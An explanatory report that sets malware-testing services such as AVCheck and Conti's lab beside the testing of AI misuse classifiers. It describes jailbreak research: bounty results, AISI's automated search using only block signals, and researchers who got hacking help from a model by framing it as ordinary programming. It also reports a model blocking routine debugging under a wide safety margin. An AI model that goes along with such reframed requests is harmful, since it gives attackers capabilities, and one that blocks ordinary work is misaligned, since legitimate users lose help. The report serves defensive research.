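Running malware takes longer than scanning it, and each product needs its own computer or virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). The internet connection is a bigger problem, because disconnecting a product keeps the test secret but makes the product weaker than the one on a victim's computer. In AV-Comparatives' test of March 2026, a sample that passed the average product's offline scan had roughly one chance in 40 of getting past the product when it was run online. This comparison slightly understates what a careful tester could learn offline, because running the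 program would also reveal some of the behavioural detections that a scan misses.

A connected product gives a more realistic result, but each run may draw the vendor's attention. The table uses two invented rates to show how quickly this risk can add up. The tester needs either 10 or 36 runs per product, the same numbers as in the guided searches against 35 engines.

| Connected runs | Chance that the vendors notice none, at 1% per run | At 5% per run |
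|---|---|---|
| 10 on one product | 90% | 60% |
| 10 on each of four products | 67% | 13% |
| 36 on each of four products | 24% | less than 0.1% |

The real rates are unknown, and the runs aren't independent. A vendor that has overlooked nine runs on one machine will probably overlook the tenth. But EDR software records what happens on the computer, so a vendor that becomes suspicious on the tenth run may be able to review the other nine.

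### Conti's testing department

On 27 February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher began publishing the internal messages of Conti, a ransomware group that had just declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The messages covered almost two years and showed that Conti operated as a business, with salaries, a personnel department, physical offices and a staff that varied between 65 and more than 100.

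According to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022), Conti employed testers, who checked its malware against security products, and crypters, who altered the malware to make it harder to detect. The two teams worked closely together, since an alteration that looked good in theory might still fail when a tester tried it. A manager called "Bentley" supervised both teams and also dealt with customers outside the group. Conti had therefore brought the whole cycle of repackaging and testing in-house, and seems to have done some of this work for others as well. (It also used outside suppliers, if the Ukrainian police are right about the man they arrested in Kyiv in 2024.)

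Krebs on Security (2022) reported that Conti budgeted several thousand dollars a month for security and antivirus products. If the figure was $5,000, Conti was spending more than 160 times the price of a Scan4You subscription. That would have been $60,000 a year, or about 0.03% of Conti's revenue in 2021, which was at least $180 million according to Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments.

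Conti spent some of this money on monitoring its own staff. In August 2021 a senior manager told a subordinate to install EDR software on every network administrator's computer and check the administrators' activity once a week. Conti was worried about dishonest staff, and evidently thought the products it was trying to evade could catch them.

Conti sometimes had trouble buying security products even when it could afford them. Check Point Research found at least one case in which a third party bought a product for Conti and charged a large premium. Krebs on Security described a similar purchase of Cobalt Strike, a program that companies use to test their own defences and that its maker sells only to approved customers. Conti budgeted $60,000 for it. About half paid for the licence, and the rest apparently went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for Conti.

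Conti had good reasons to do its own testing. It mostly attacked companies with revenues of more than $100 million, which tend to use enterprise security products, and a scan by dozens of consumer engines is a poor guide to whether those products would detect its malware. An outside service could also have been hacked or have given its records to the police. But staff at an in-house lab know what it does and can read its messages, and Conti's records became public even though no police force had seized a server.

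### Access that vendors try not to sell

Anyone can buy a consumer antivirus product, but vendors of enterprise products try to identify their customers. Uren (2025), in *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked*, points out that criminals can't easily buy enterprise products for testing, and that a trade in access to them has grown up as a result.

Most of the evidence for this trade comes from *Top Tier Target*, which the American security company SentinelOne published in April 2025. SentinelOne sells an EDR product with two main parts, an agent that runs on each computer and a console where the customer's staff see alerts and change settings. Criminals want the agent so they can test malware against it, and a victim's console so they can switch off the victim's protection. On criminal forums and messaging services, SentinelOne found people offering to sell or rent such access and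 others looking for it.

Some criminals steal their access with malware that collects passwords. This malware often captures the logins of company employees, and if an employee has reused that password for the security console, the thief can get into that too. Other groups try bribery, and SentinelOne has seen offers of more than $20,000 to employees of companies that criminals wanted to enter.

SentinelOne also described what sellers call "EDR Testing-as-a-Service", which lets customers test malware against several enterprise products without obtaining them. This is the CAV business adapted to products that monitor running programs. Uren, whose podcast SentinelOne sponsors, explains that the operators put these test systems behind a firewall so that the products can't send the malware to their vendors. If the firewall also blocks requests for cloud verdicts, customers get only the less reliable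 offline verdict. SentinelOne showed an advertisement for one proposed service but gave no prices or customer numbers, so the size of this business is unclear.

Large groups test against several products before they attack. SentinelOne cited leaked messages from Black Basta, another ransomware group, whose members tested their tools against products from SentinelOne, CrowdStrike, Carbon Black and Palo Alto Networks. A group that knows which product a victim uses might need to test against only that one. Black Basta probably tested against several because it wanted tools that it could use on many victims, or because it didn't know in advance which products they would have.

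The ransomware group Nitrogen buys genuine licences for security products by impersonating real companies, using web and email addresses that resemble theirs. SentinelOne says that Nitrogen usually approaches small resellers, which tend to check their customers less carefully, and keeps its contact with them short. Nitrogen can then use an official copy of the product without having to trust another criminal.

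Vendors have more control here than they had over the engines inside Scan4You. SentinelOne looks for unusual console logins and for misuse of the codes that connect an agent to a customer's account, and it revokes access that has leaked. The agent may stay on the criminal's computer, but it loses contact with the rest of the platform, so the criminal's test becomes closer to an offline one. SentinelOne has also asked the staff who deal with resellers and customers to report odd orders, and has automated some of the checks. These measures could cause problems for small, new companies, because they are the honest customers who look most like the fake ones Nitrogen invented.

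### What Palo Alto Networks saw on an attacker's test machines

Palo Alto Networks' *TA Phone Home* (2024) shows how much a connected test can reveal. The company was helping a client that criminals were trying to extort. The criminals had bought access to the client's network from a broker, someone who breaks into networks and sells access to them. During the investigation, Palo Alto Networks found two computers that were involved in the attack but the client didn't recognise.

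The two machines belonged to the attackers' side. Somebody had installed Cortex XDR, Palo Alto Networks' own EDR product, on them to test a tool meant to disable such products. The tool failed against Cortex XDR. The machines were also connected to the client's network, which let the investigators reach them without the attackers knowing.

Researchers at Palo Alto Networks recovered part of the attackers' shared files and some browsing history from one machine. The files included several copies of the disabling tool, installation files for an EDR product and a long list of internet addresses with login details, some of which probably belonged to computers already hacked. The company shared its findings with other security companies in the Cyber Threat Alliance, so their customers may have benefited from a test the attackers meant to keep private.

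There were also video recordings of the tool working against various security products, identical to those a seller on criminal forums used to advertise subscriptions to it. A buyer of such a tool is paying for tests the seller has already done.

The investigators used these files to identify a suspect. One recording showed part of a name on the taskbar. Another file was an invoice between two companies in Kazakhstan. They found a professional profile with a matching first name at one of the companies, which had five employees. They concluded with moderate confidence that this man was at least one of the people behind the seller's account, and that he had probably helped to develop the tool.

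They were less sure about his part in the extortion. Several people could have shared the test machine, and Palo Alto Networks found no sign that anyone had used it in the attack except to test the tool. The company has not published his name. Its conclusions rest on its own reading of the files, which no court has examined.

The attackers' mistake was to connect their test machine to a network that investigators were about to search. A more careful group would have kept the two apart, and there would have been no case to report, so this one is weak evidence of how often vendors find such machines. The test result would also have been of limited use. *TA Phone Home* (Thomas, Cruz and Dinh, 2025), a conference paper on the same case, describes the installed agent as an old version. Even if the tool had disabled that agent, the attackers would not have known how well it would work against the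 current version.

### The seizure of AVCheck

Public services stayed in business as private labs grew. According to The Record, AVCheck and the crypting sites connected with it had served criminals for more than a decade by 2025. Dutch police considered AVCheck one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world.

On 15 May 2025 American prosecutors applied to a federal court in Texas for warrants to seize the domains AVCheck.net, Cryptor.biz, Cryptor.live and Crypt.guru. American, Dutch and Finnish authorities took over the domains and the server behind them on 27 May, and announced the seizure two days later. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas described the four sites as parts of one "crypting syndicate".

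Before the seizure, investigators posed as customers, bought services from the sites and analysed them. They told the court that the services were designed for cybercrime. Such purchases show what an operator offers to a stranger, which helps to answer the defence Ruslans Bondars tried at his trial, that a scanner is a neutral tool with lawful uses. Prosecutors had less to prove this time, because an American court can approve a seizure on probable cause, a much lower standard than the one a jury applies.

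In court filings, the FBI connected the sites with Ryuk, a ransomware group. It said that Ryuk's members used Cryptor.biz in developing and deploying their ransomware, and it linked one person who had worked on the ransomware to accounts at several CAV and crypting services. The FBI had also come across Cryptor.biz in at least 37 other investigations, involving 29 of its field offices, about half of the total.

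These 37 investigations involved the crypter, and the number for AVCheck would be different. They show how widespread the crypter was, but not how much it contributed to any of the crimes. A single crypted program might turn up in many investigations, because one malware seller can have thousands of buyers, as a Scan4You customer did for his keylogger. The Netherlands Police gave some separate support for AVCheck's importance, reporting that suspects in Operation Endgame commonly used services of this kind.

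Dutch police also tried to frighten AVCheck's customers with a fake login page that displayed a warning. A customer who tried to log in, unaware of the seizure, would learn that the police knew about the site and might well wonder whether they had recorded the attempt. At the same time, the police announced that their investigation had produced important evidence about the users and administrators of AVCheck, Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru.

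Counter-antivirus services depend on products obtained from the antivirus companies they work against, so the police brought in a group of these companies from Project Melissa, a Dutch partnership between the authorities and the security industry. The police did not say what the companies did. A vendor could, for instance, look for the licences such a service was using, or search its own records for the service's queries, as Trend Micro had done with Scan4You's address checks.

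CyberScoop's *Top counter antivirus service disrupted in global takedown* (2025) counted the AVCheck seizure as the fourth major action against malware operations in about a week. The others included actions against Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program that had infected about 10 million computers, and against DanaBot, which criminals could rent.

### The arrest at Schiphol

The seizure of AVCheck came before the arrest of its alleged operator, whereas Scan4You closed a few weeks after police arrested its operators. The alleged AVCheck operator, a Dutch citizen, removed himself from the Dutch population register and left for the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure, according to SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands*, which summarises a report in The Register. Investigators kept looking for him abroad.

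Military police arrested the man, aged 33, at Schiphol Airport near Amsterdam when he returned on a Sunday evening in January 2026. The date must have been 11 January, seven and a half months after the seizure, because Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026), published on Friday 16 January, places the arrest on the previous weekend.

Hackread reported that data from AVCheck's servers had led investigators to him and to two Amsterdam companies that allegedly helped him run the service. If so, the police might not have been able to arrest him before the seizure, because they needed the servers to identify him. But they had already mentioned evidence against the administrators in May 2025, so they may have known who he was but lacked proof, or missed him before he left.

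Hackread also reported that AVCheck was thought to have helped criminals refine Lumma Stealer. As with the Target breach and Scan4You, it is hard to say how much the tests helped. Lumma's developers had many customers and a strong reason to keep their program undetected, and would presumably have found another way to test it without AVCheck.

The police seized the man's phones, computers and other storage devices, and he was still in custody when the first reports appeared. Dutch prosecutors have not published his name. They do not appear to have announced a trial or verdict by early December 2026, so his role is still only alleged.

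### What a seizure can achieve

Closing a CAV service inconveniences its customers, but probably not for long. Scan4You closed in May 2017 and the police seized AVCheck in May 2025. If criminals lose their main testing service once in eight years and take a month to replace it, they are without one for about 1% of the time. The FBI's evidence suggests that some need much less time. The Ryuk developer already had accounts at several services and could have switched the same day.

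Those accounts were also a risk to the developer. People who test malware tend to reuse email addresses, nicknames and payment accounts, so one service's customer records can help investigators connect a person to other services. These records may be more useful to the police than closing the service. American investigators used email addresses and other data connected with the four sites to link the sites to ransomware groups. Scan4You's owners had given themselves away in a similar way.

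A seizure also makes the next service harder to trust. Since May 2025, customers have known that investigators bought subscriptions to AVCheck and collected evidence on its users while it was still open. They can't tell whether the police are also watching its successor, and even an honest operator has no good way to prove that they aren't. AVCheck had a long record of reliable service, so a similar record does little to reassure customers.

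The seizure of a testing service matters less to customers who can afford a private lab, as Conti easily could. Seizures therefore probably do the most damage to small customers, who are more numerous but individually less dangerous. Ryuk, a large ransomware group that still relied on outside services, is a partial exception.

One argument for leaving such a service open for a while is that it provides information about its customers. Trend Micro blocked some malicious addresses because it could see Scan4You's customers checking them, and Dutch investigators collected evidence on AVCheck over several years. Closing the service ends this source of information, and customers who move to their own disconnected labs are much harder to observe. But the police can't leave a service running indefinitely while it helps criminals prepare attacks that the police could have prevented.

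### Where AVCheck's customers went

The American and Dutch announcements of the seizure gave no figures for AVCheck's customers, its income or the number of files it scanned, and they came too early to show where the customers would go. For Scan4You, Trend Micro at least had data on a rival's address checks. Without similar data for AVCheck, any claim that its customers stopped testing, or that they all moved elsewhere, is a guess.

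SentinelOne described the trade in EDR testing a month before the seizure, so the trade developed while AVCheck was still open and is not evidence that AVCheck's customers moved. It may have attracted some of them later, but it may also have served different people, who wanted to test against enterprise products that AVCheck didn't offer.

Criminals could still get their malware disguised after AVCheck was seized, since the crypters HeartCrypt and Shanya both stayed in use into November 2025. Their sellers needed some way to check their work, but they could have done this on their own computers, so the crypters' continued use doesn't show that another CAV service had replaced AVCheck.

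Operation Endgame has continued to find large targets. In 2026 the Netherlands Police announced an action against Amadey and StealC, two programs that spread malware or steal passwords. The police and their partners seized servers holding more than 24 million login credentials from at least 384,000 computers. These numbers show that password theft remained a large business. But some of the thefts may date from before AVCheck was seized in May 2025, so it's unclear whether the seizure made password theft any harder.

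Antivirus companies could probably measure the effect of AVCheck's closure better than the police, because they know when a new malicious file first reached a customer and when their product first detected it. If criminals were testing less after 27 May 2025, more new files should have been detectable on the day they appeared, and the rest should have been detected sooner. Even then, it would be hard to separate this effect from that of the actions against Lumma Stealer and DanaBot in the same fortnight, which took a lot of malware out of circulation whether or not anyone had tested it.

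Dutch prosecutors seem to accept that single seizures are not enough. In *Cybercrimebeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), a report from the public prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie), they and the police describe cybercrime as a criminal supply chain and say they want to permanently disrupt the business models behind it. They acknowledge that they have too few investigators and must choose their cases. Among other measures, they propose requiring hosting companies to check who their customers are and refuse cryptocurrency for a first payment.

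Such rules would make it more expensive to open a successor to AVCheck, because a public service needs a server that strangers can reach. They would have little effect on a private lab, because a gang can keep its test machines in its own office. The gang still has to get a copy of each security product from outside, and it is up to the vendors and their resellers to check who is buying.

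## AI misuse classifiers and the first automated probing, 2025 to early 2026

Companies that offer AI models over the internet have an advantage over antivirus vendors because they keep both the model and its detectors on their own servers. An attacker who wants to test an input against those detectors has to send it to the company.

These detectors are misuse classifiers, models that read requests to an AI system, or its answers, and block those they judge dangerous. They back up the main model, which companies also train to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does so across many requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks. Someone without scientific training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell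 right answers from wrong ones, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of little use.

### On the request, on the answer or inside the model

An input classifier examines the request before the model answers. It can stop a dangerous request early, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. An output classifier examines the answer itself, where any dangerous information has to appear. Chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output classifier has to keep evaluating unfinished text.

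The third option is to monitor the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. It is a little like behavioural detection in an antivirus product, because it monitors the model as it runs.

Wherever the classifier is placed, the user normally sees either an answer or a block, so an attacker gets one yes or no per query, as with an antivirus engine.

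### How written rules become a classifier

Antivirus companies learn mostly from captured malware. Anthropic instead generated the training examples for its Constitutional Classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, the list allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and forbade help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

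A language model without the usual safety training then wrote requests and answers in every category, and another model removed any refusals. Anthropic made more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. It also added harmless requests from contractors so that the classifiers would learn what to allow. Finally, it trained language models on the labelled examples. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for a real attack.

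The output classifier needed special training because it has to judge unfinished answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The service can't undo a stop, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate so far. Sharma and colleagues gradually shifted the training from the current estimate to the highest so far.

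Setting the threshold raises the same problem as in an antivirus engine. Anthropic's first prototype was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. For the next version, Anthropic greatly expanded the list of allowed content, recalibrated the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. That version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than a model without classifiers, or about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

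According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the improved classifiers. The company generated the 10,000 attacks in this test automatically, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform against a person who keeps adapting to the answers.

### What human testers achieved

Anthropic tested the strict prototype with people first. It invited 405 of 800 applicants to a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and 183 of them were active over two months. It offered them up to $15,000 to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

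Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (likely range about 3,200 to 7,400) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but none answered more than five when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Some of the best results owed more to the grading than to the attack. For example, long, rambling answers could score well without being very useful.

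Anthropic traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a software error. The service had continued to send up to 128 tokens after the output classifier correctly flagged the answer.

The programmer Simon Willison criticised the test's goal because he would also have counted a partial jailbreak, one that worked on only some of the questions, as a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success does much less damage when a process has many steps. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. In a simplified version of their calculation, an attacker needs detailed answers for ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But real steps aren't independent or equally difficult, and Willison's objection is strongest for an attacker who already knows most of the process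 and may need help with only one or two steps.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a later version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first of the eight questions, so the count may leave out people who failed it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

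The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants quickly learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have updated them and investigated users who kept triggering them. This gave participants a fixed detector to work against, which is also what customers of counter-antivirus services pay for.

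### Judging both halves of a conversation

Further testing exposed a weakness in the design. The input classifier examined only the request and the output classifier only the answer, so an attacker could try to make each look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which examines the answer together with the request.

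A crypter leaves a malicious program working as before, but a model makes more mistakes when it has to decode a disguised request and disguise its answer. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Its score fell to 49% under one kind of disguise and 32.3% under another, and guessing would have scored about 25%. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

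The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair it replaced. Anthropic reduced this with a two-stage design, in which a small classifier that uses about a third as much computation as the full one screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the full classifier. A false alarm in the first stage adds some computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first classifier can be small and over-cautious.

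If the full classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and a tenth of the traffic reaches it, the two stages together use 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average, less than half as much as running the full classifier on every exchange. With newer models and more efficient software, Anthropic reduced its total compute use by a factor of 5.4. OpenAI also uses two stages for some of its models, but its first stage checks the topic, for instance whether a conversation concerns biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak.

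### A probe that costs almost nothing

In the small classifier's design, the first stage had to process all the traffic and accounted for more than three quarters of the remaining computation. Anthropic replaced it with a probe. The main model already calculates its activations, so the probe only has to multiply each one by a learned weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

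A single odd token could easily set off such a simple detector, so during training Anthropic averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens. Only a consistent run of high scores would then count as harmful. Anthropic also gave more weight in training to the places where the probe scored harm as most likely, because otherwise the probe would learn to flag the harmless opening of any conversation that later turned dangerous.

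A probe of this kind is a linear classifier, like the spam filters that Lowd and Meek studied. Their result doesn't carry over directly, because a spammer can change the words that the filter scores, while a user of an AI model controls only the text and can't set the activations one by one. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that this makes probes harder to fool. The direct evidence supports a narrower claim, that probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes and so work better together than either does alone.

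Each new model needs a new probe because its activations are different. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models and found that larger models are easier to monitor this way. They measured how often a probe ranks a harmless example above a harmful one. On a task about true and false statements, this error fell by about 14% with every doubling of model size in one model family, from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest. The probe for the largest model also needed far fewer labelled examples. The tasks included jailbreaks, but Wu and Wei used a fixed set of examples rather than attackers who could keep adapting.

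### One serious flaw in 198,000 attempts

In the final system, the probe monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second stage, which weights the probe's score at 55% and a separate classifier's at 45%. Anthropic ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

The table compares the four designs that Anthropic tested with people. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

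| Design | Computing cost (first = 100) | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The final system refused about a third fewer queries than the first-generation design in the table, which refused 0.073%. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, but this compares the new rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The two intermediate designs refused slightly fewer queries than the final one.

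Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. This is the lowest rate in the table, but it is based on only one flaw. If the final system had been as weak as the first design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it had been as strong as the exchange classifier, that chance would have been nearly 50%. The test therefore suggests that the final system is stronger than the first generation, but can't show that it is stronger than the designs in between.

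A bounty programme can also miss what more determined people would find. No participant found a universal jailbreak in the two-stage design without the probe, but expert testers outside the programme did. Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, employs experts who pose as attackers, try to break companies' safeguards and report what they find. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The second model took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

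AISI had nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, including both models in the comparison. The safeguards made the attacks take longer to find, but once found, they worked about equally well on both models. The comparison covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. It measures whether a model complied with harmful requests, and AISI cautions that the answers may not be accurate or usable by a beginner. AISI also expects that a beginner would take far longer than an expert to find a similar attack.

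Other subjects have weaker protection. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, AISI's Davies (2025) contrasted 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies may have put more work into biology, but AISI points out that a subject with few harmless uses is also easier to block. A more capable model isn't necessarily better protected. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in scientific ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks.

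Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can cheaply remove the training to refuse and switch off any separate classifier, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. A malware author has to get past the antivirus product on the victim's computer, whereas someone misusing a downloaded model only has to defeat the safeguards on their own copy.

### 660,000 queries for $330

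In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had got past two deployed classifiers using only "blocked" or "not blocked" as feedback. The search cost about $330 and took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier, and cost about $210 and took about 800,000 queries against OpenAI's. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak.

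Each query cost about 0.05 cents for Anthropic's classifier and 0.03 cents for OpenAI's, close to what Scan4You's heaviest subscribers paid per scan. A person sending one request a minute, day and night, would need 15 months to send 660,000, so testing by humans reveals little about attacks on this scale.

But the $330 doesn't include the months AISI spent developing the search. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people with less time and smaller query budgets. However, the program only has to be developed once. AISI could use its working version against both companies, and a criminal who built one could sell access to people who couldn't build their own, as crypter sellers do.

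AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans. On an ordinary account, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban long before the search finished. The experiment therefore tested the classifiers without the companies' other defences. AISI gave both companies its results before publication, and both built mitigations against this attack. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough, and recommends monitoring across queries as well.

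The announcement describes Anthropic's system by its record in the 2025 tests and doesn't mention the design with the probe, so it is unclear how that design would have performed against the same search.

### Results for the models of 2026

In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini.

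FAR.AI published a direct comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), on 29 July. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their components, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

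Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000. Some of the components that worked against the weaker models came from public forums, where anyone could find them in about 15 minutes.

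FAR.AI's $14,000 and AISI's $330 come from different kinds of tests, so they do not show that classifiers had become more than forty times stronger. FAR.AI tested newer models, counted a jailbreak as universal by a different rule and tried combinations of known attacks, whereas AISI had spent months building a new attack. FAR.AI warns that its figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and that for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the result shows that the cheap, familiar attacks no longer worked.

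Models with weaker defences matter even to companies with strong classifiers, because someone who wants dangerous help can choose which company's model to ask. FAR.AI argues that the two developers with weaker defences could close most of the gap by adopting defences their competitors already use.

Hacking is harder to police than biological weapons because the same request may come from a criminal or from someone protecting a network. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), published on 24 November, reports results from 1,849 prompts. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time. Every leading closed model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. These figures cover each model with all its safeguards, so they don't show how much the classifiers contributed. A low rate alone also doesn't make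 a model good at this task, since it could achieve one by refusing everybody. Most people who ask for help with security are defenders, and Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

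## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5, summer 2026

Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026 for nearly three weeks after researchers at Amazon got hacking requests past its cybersecurity classifier. The American government considered the weakness serious enough to restrict the model, while Anthropic considered it minor.

Anthropic released the underlying model in two versions on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that used it to secure software. Fable 5 was for the general public. When its classifiers blocked a request about cybersecurity, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

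According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, government testers and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards and had found some weaknesses but no universal jailbreak. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, noted that AISI had within hours developed a jailbreak for single exchanges, and within days had extended it to longer, multi-step tasks.

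### Three days in public

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June that its researchers had jailbroken the new model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to do so, citing a "national security threat" that it didn't explain. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or take it down, and that Amodei had declined, SiliconANGLE reported. Both accounts could be true, since Amodei may have declined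 because he had seen too little evidence.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both versions, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone, and users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m. Peter Swire, the law professor who had studied when secrecy helps security, said in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that the administration's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included".

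On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What the safety margin blocks

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity work that its classifiers should and shouldn't block. They should always block work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or hiding malware from antivirus products, as crypters do. For Fable 5, they should also block the riskier work of security professionals, such as writing exploits (programs that attack through a software flaw), because they can't distinguish authorized users from others. They should allow debugging, analysis of captured malware and most searches for flaws that other tools can find.

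In practice Fable 5 blocked many searches for such flaws and some ordinary debugging. This was deliberate. Anthropic allowed only requests that looked very clearly safe, leaving what it calls a safety margin, which was much larger than for any earlier model. One reason for a margin is that a request may not show how dangerous the answer will be. Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model could find, but nobody knows what flaws code contains until someone has looked.

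A hypothetical example shows how the safety margin limits a bypass. Suppose the classifier scores routine debugging at 10, a search for simple flaws at 35, a search for flaws that only top experts could find at 60, and building an attack at 90. A threshold of 50 would block only the last two. A safety margin that lowers the threshold to 30 would also block the search for simple flaws.

Suppose somebody finds a way of phrasing requests that lowers each score by 15 points. The search for simple flaws then scores 20 and gets through. The expert search scores 45, so the classifier still blocks it, though the higher threshold would have let it through. The bypass therefore works only for requests that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. A phrasing that lowered scores by 65 points would let even the attack through.

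Real disguises lower some scores more than others. Phrasing that makes a request look like routine programming, for example, may work much better for some dangerous requests than for others. A report of only harmless results therefore doesn't prove that the same phrasing would fail on a more harmful request.

Users noticed the margin immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* used the question "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the filters were.

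### How serious the gap was

The fullest public account of Amazon's test comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and built some of the first bug bounty programmes. Anthropic had shown her the researchers' paper. She explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but helped when they presented the task as ordinary programming work. They needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

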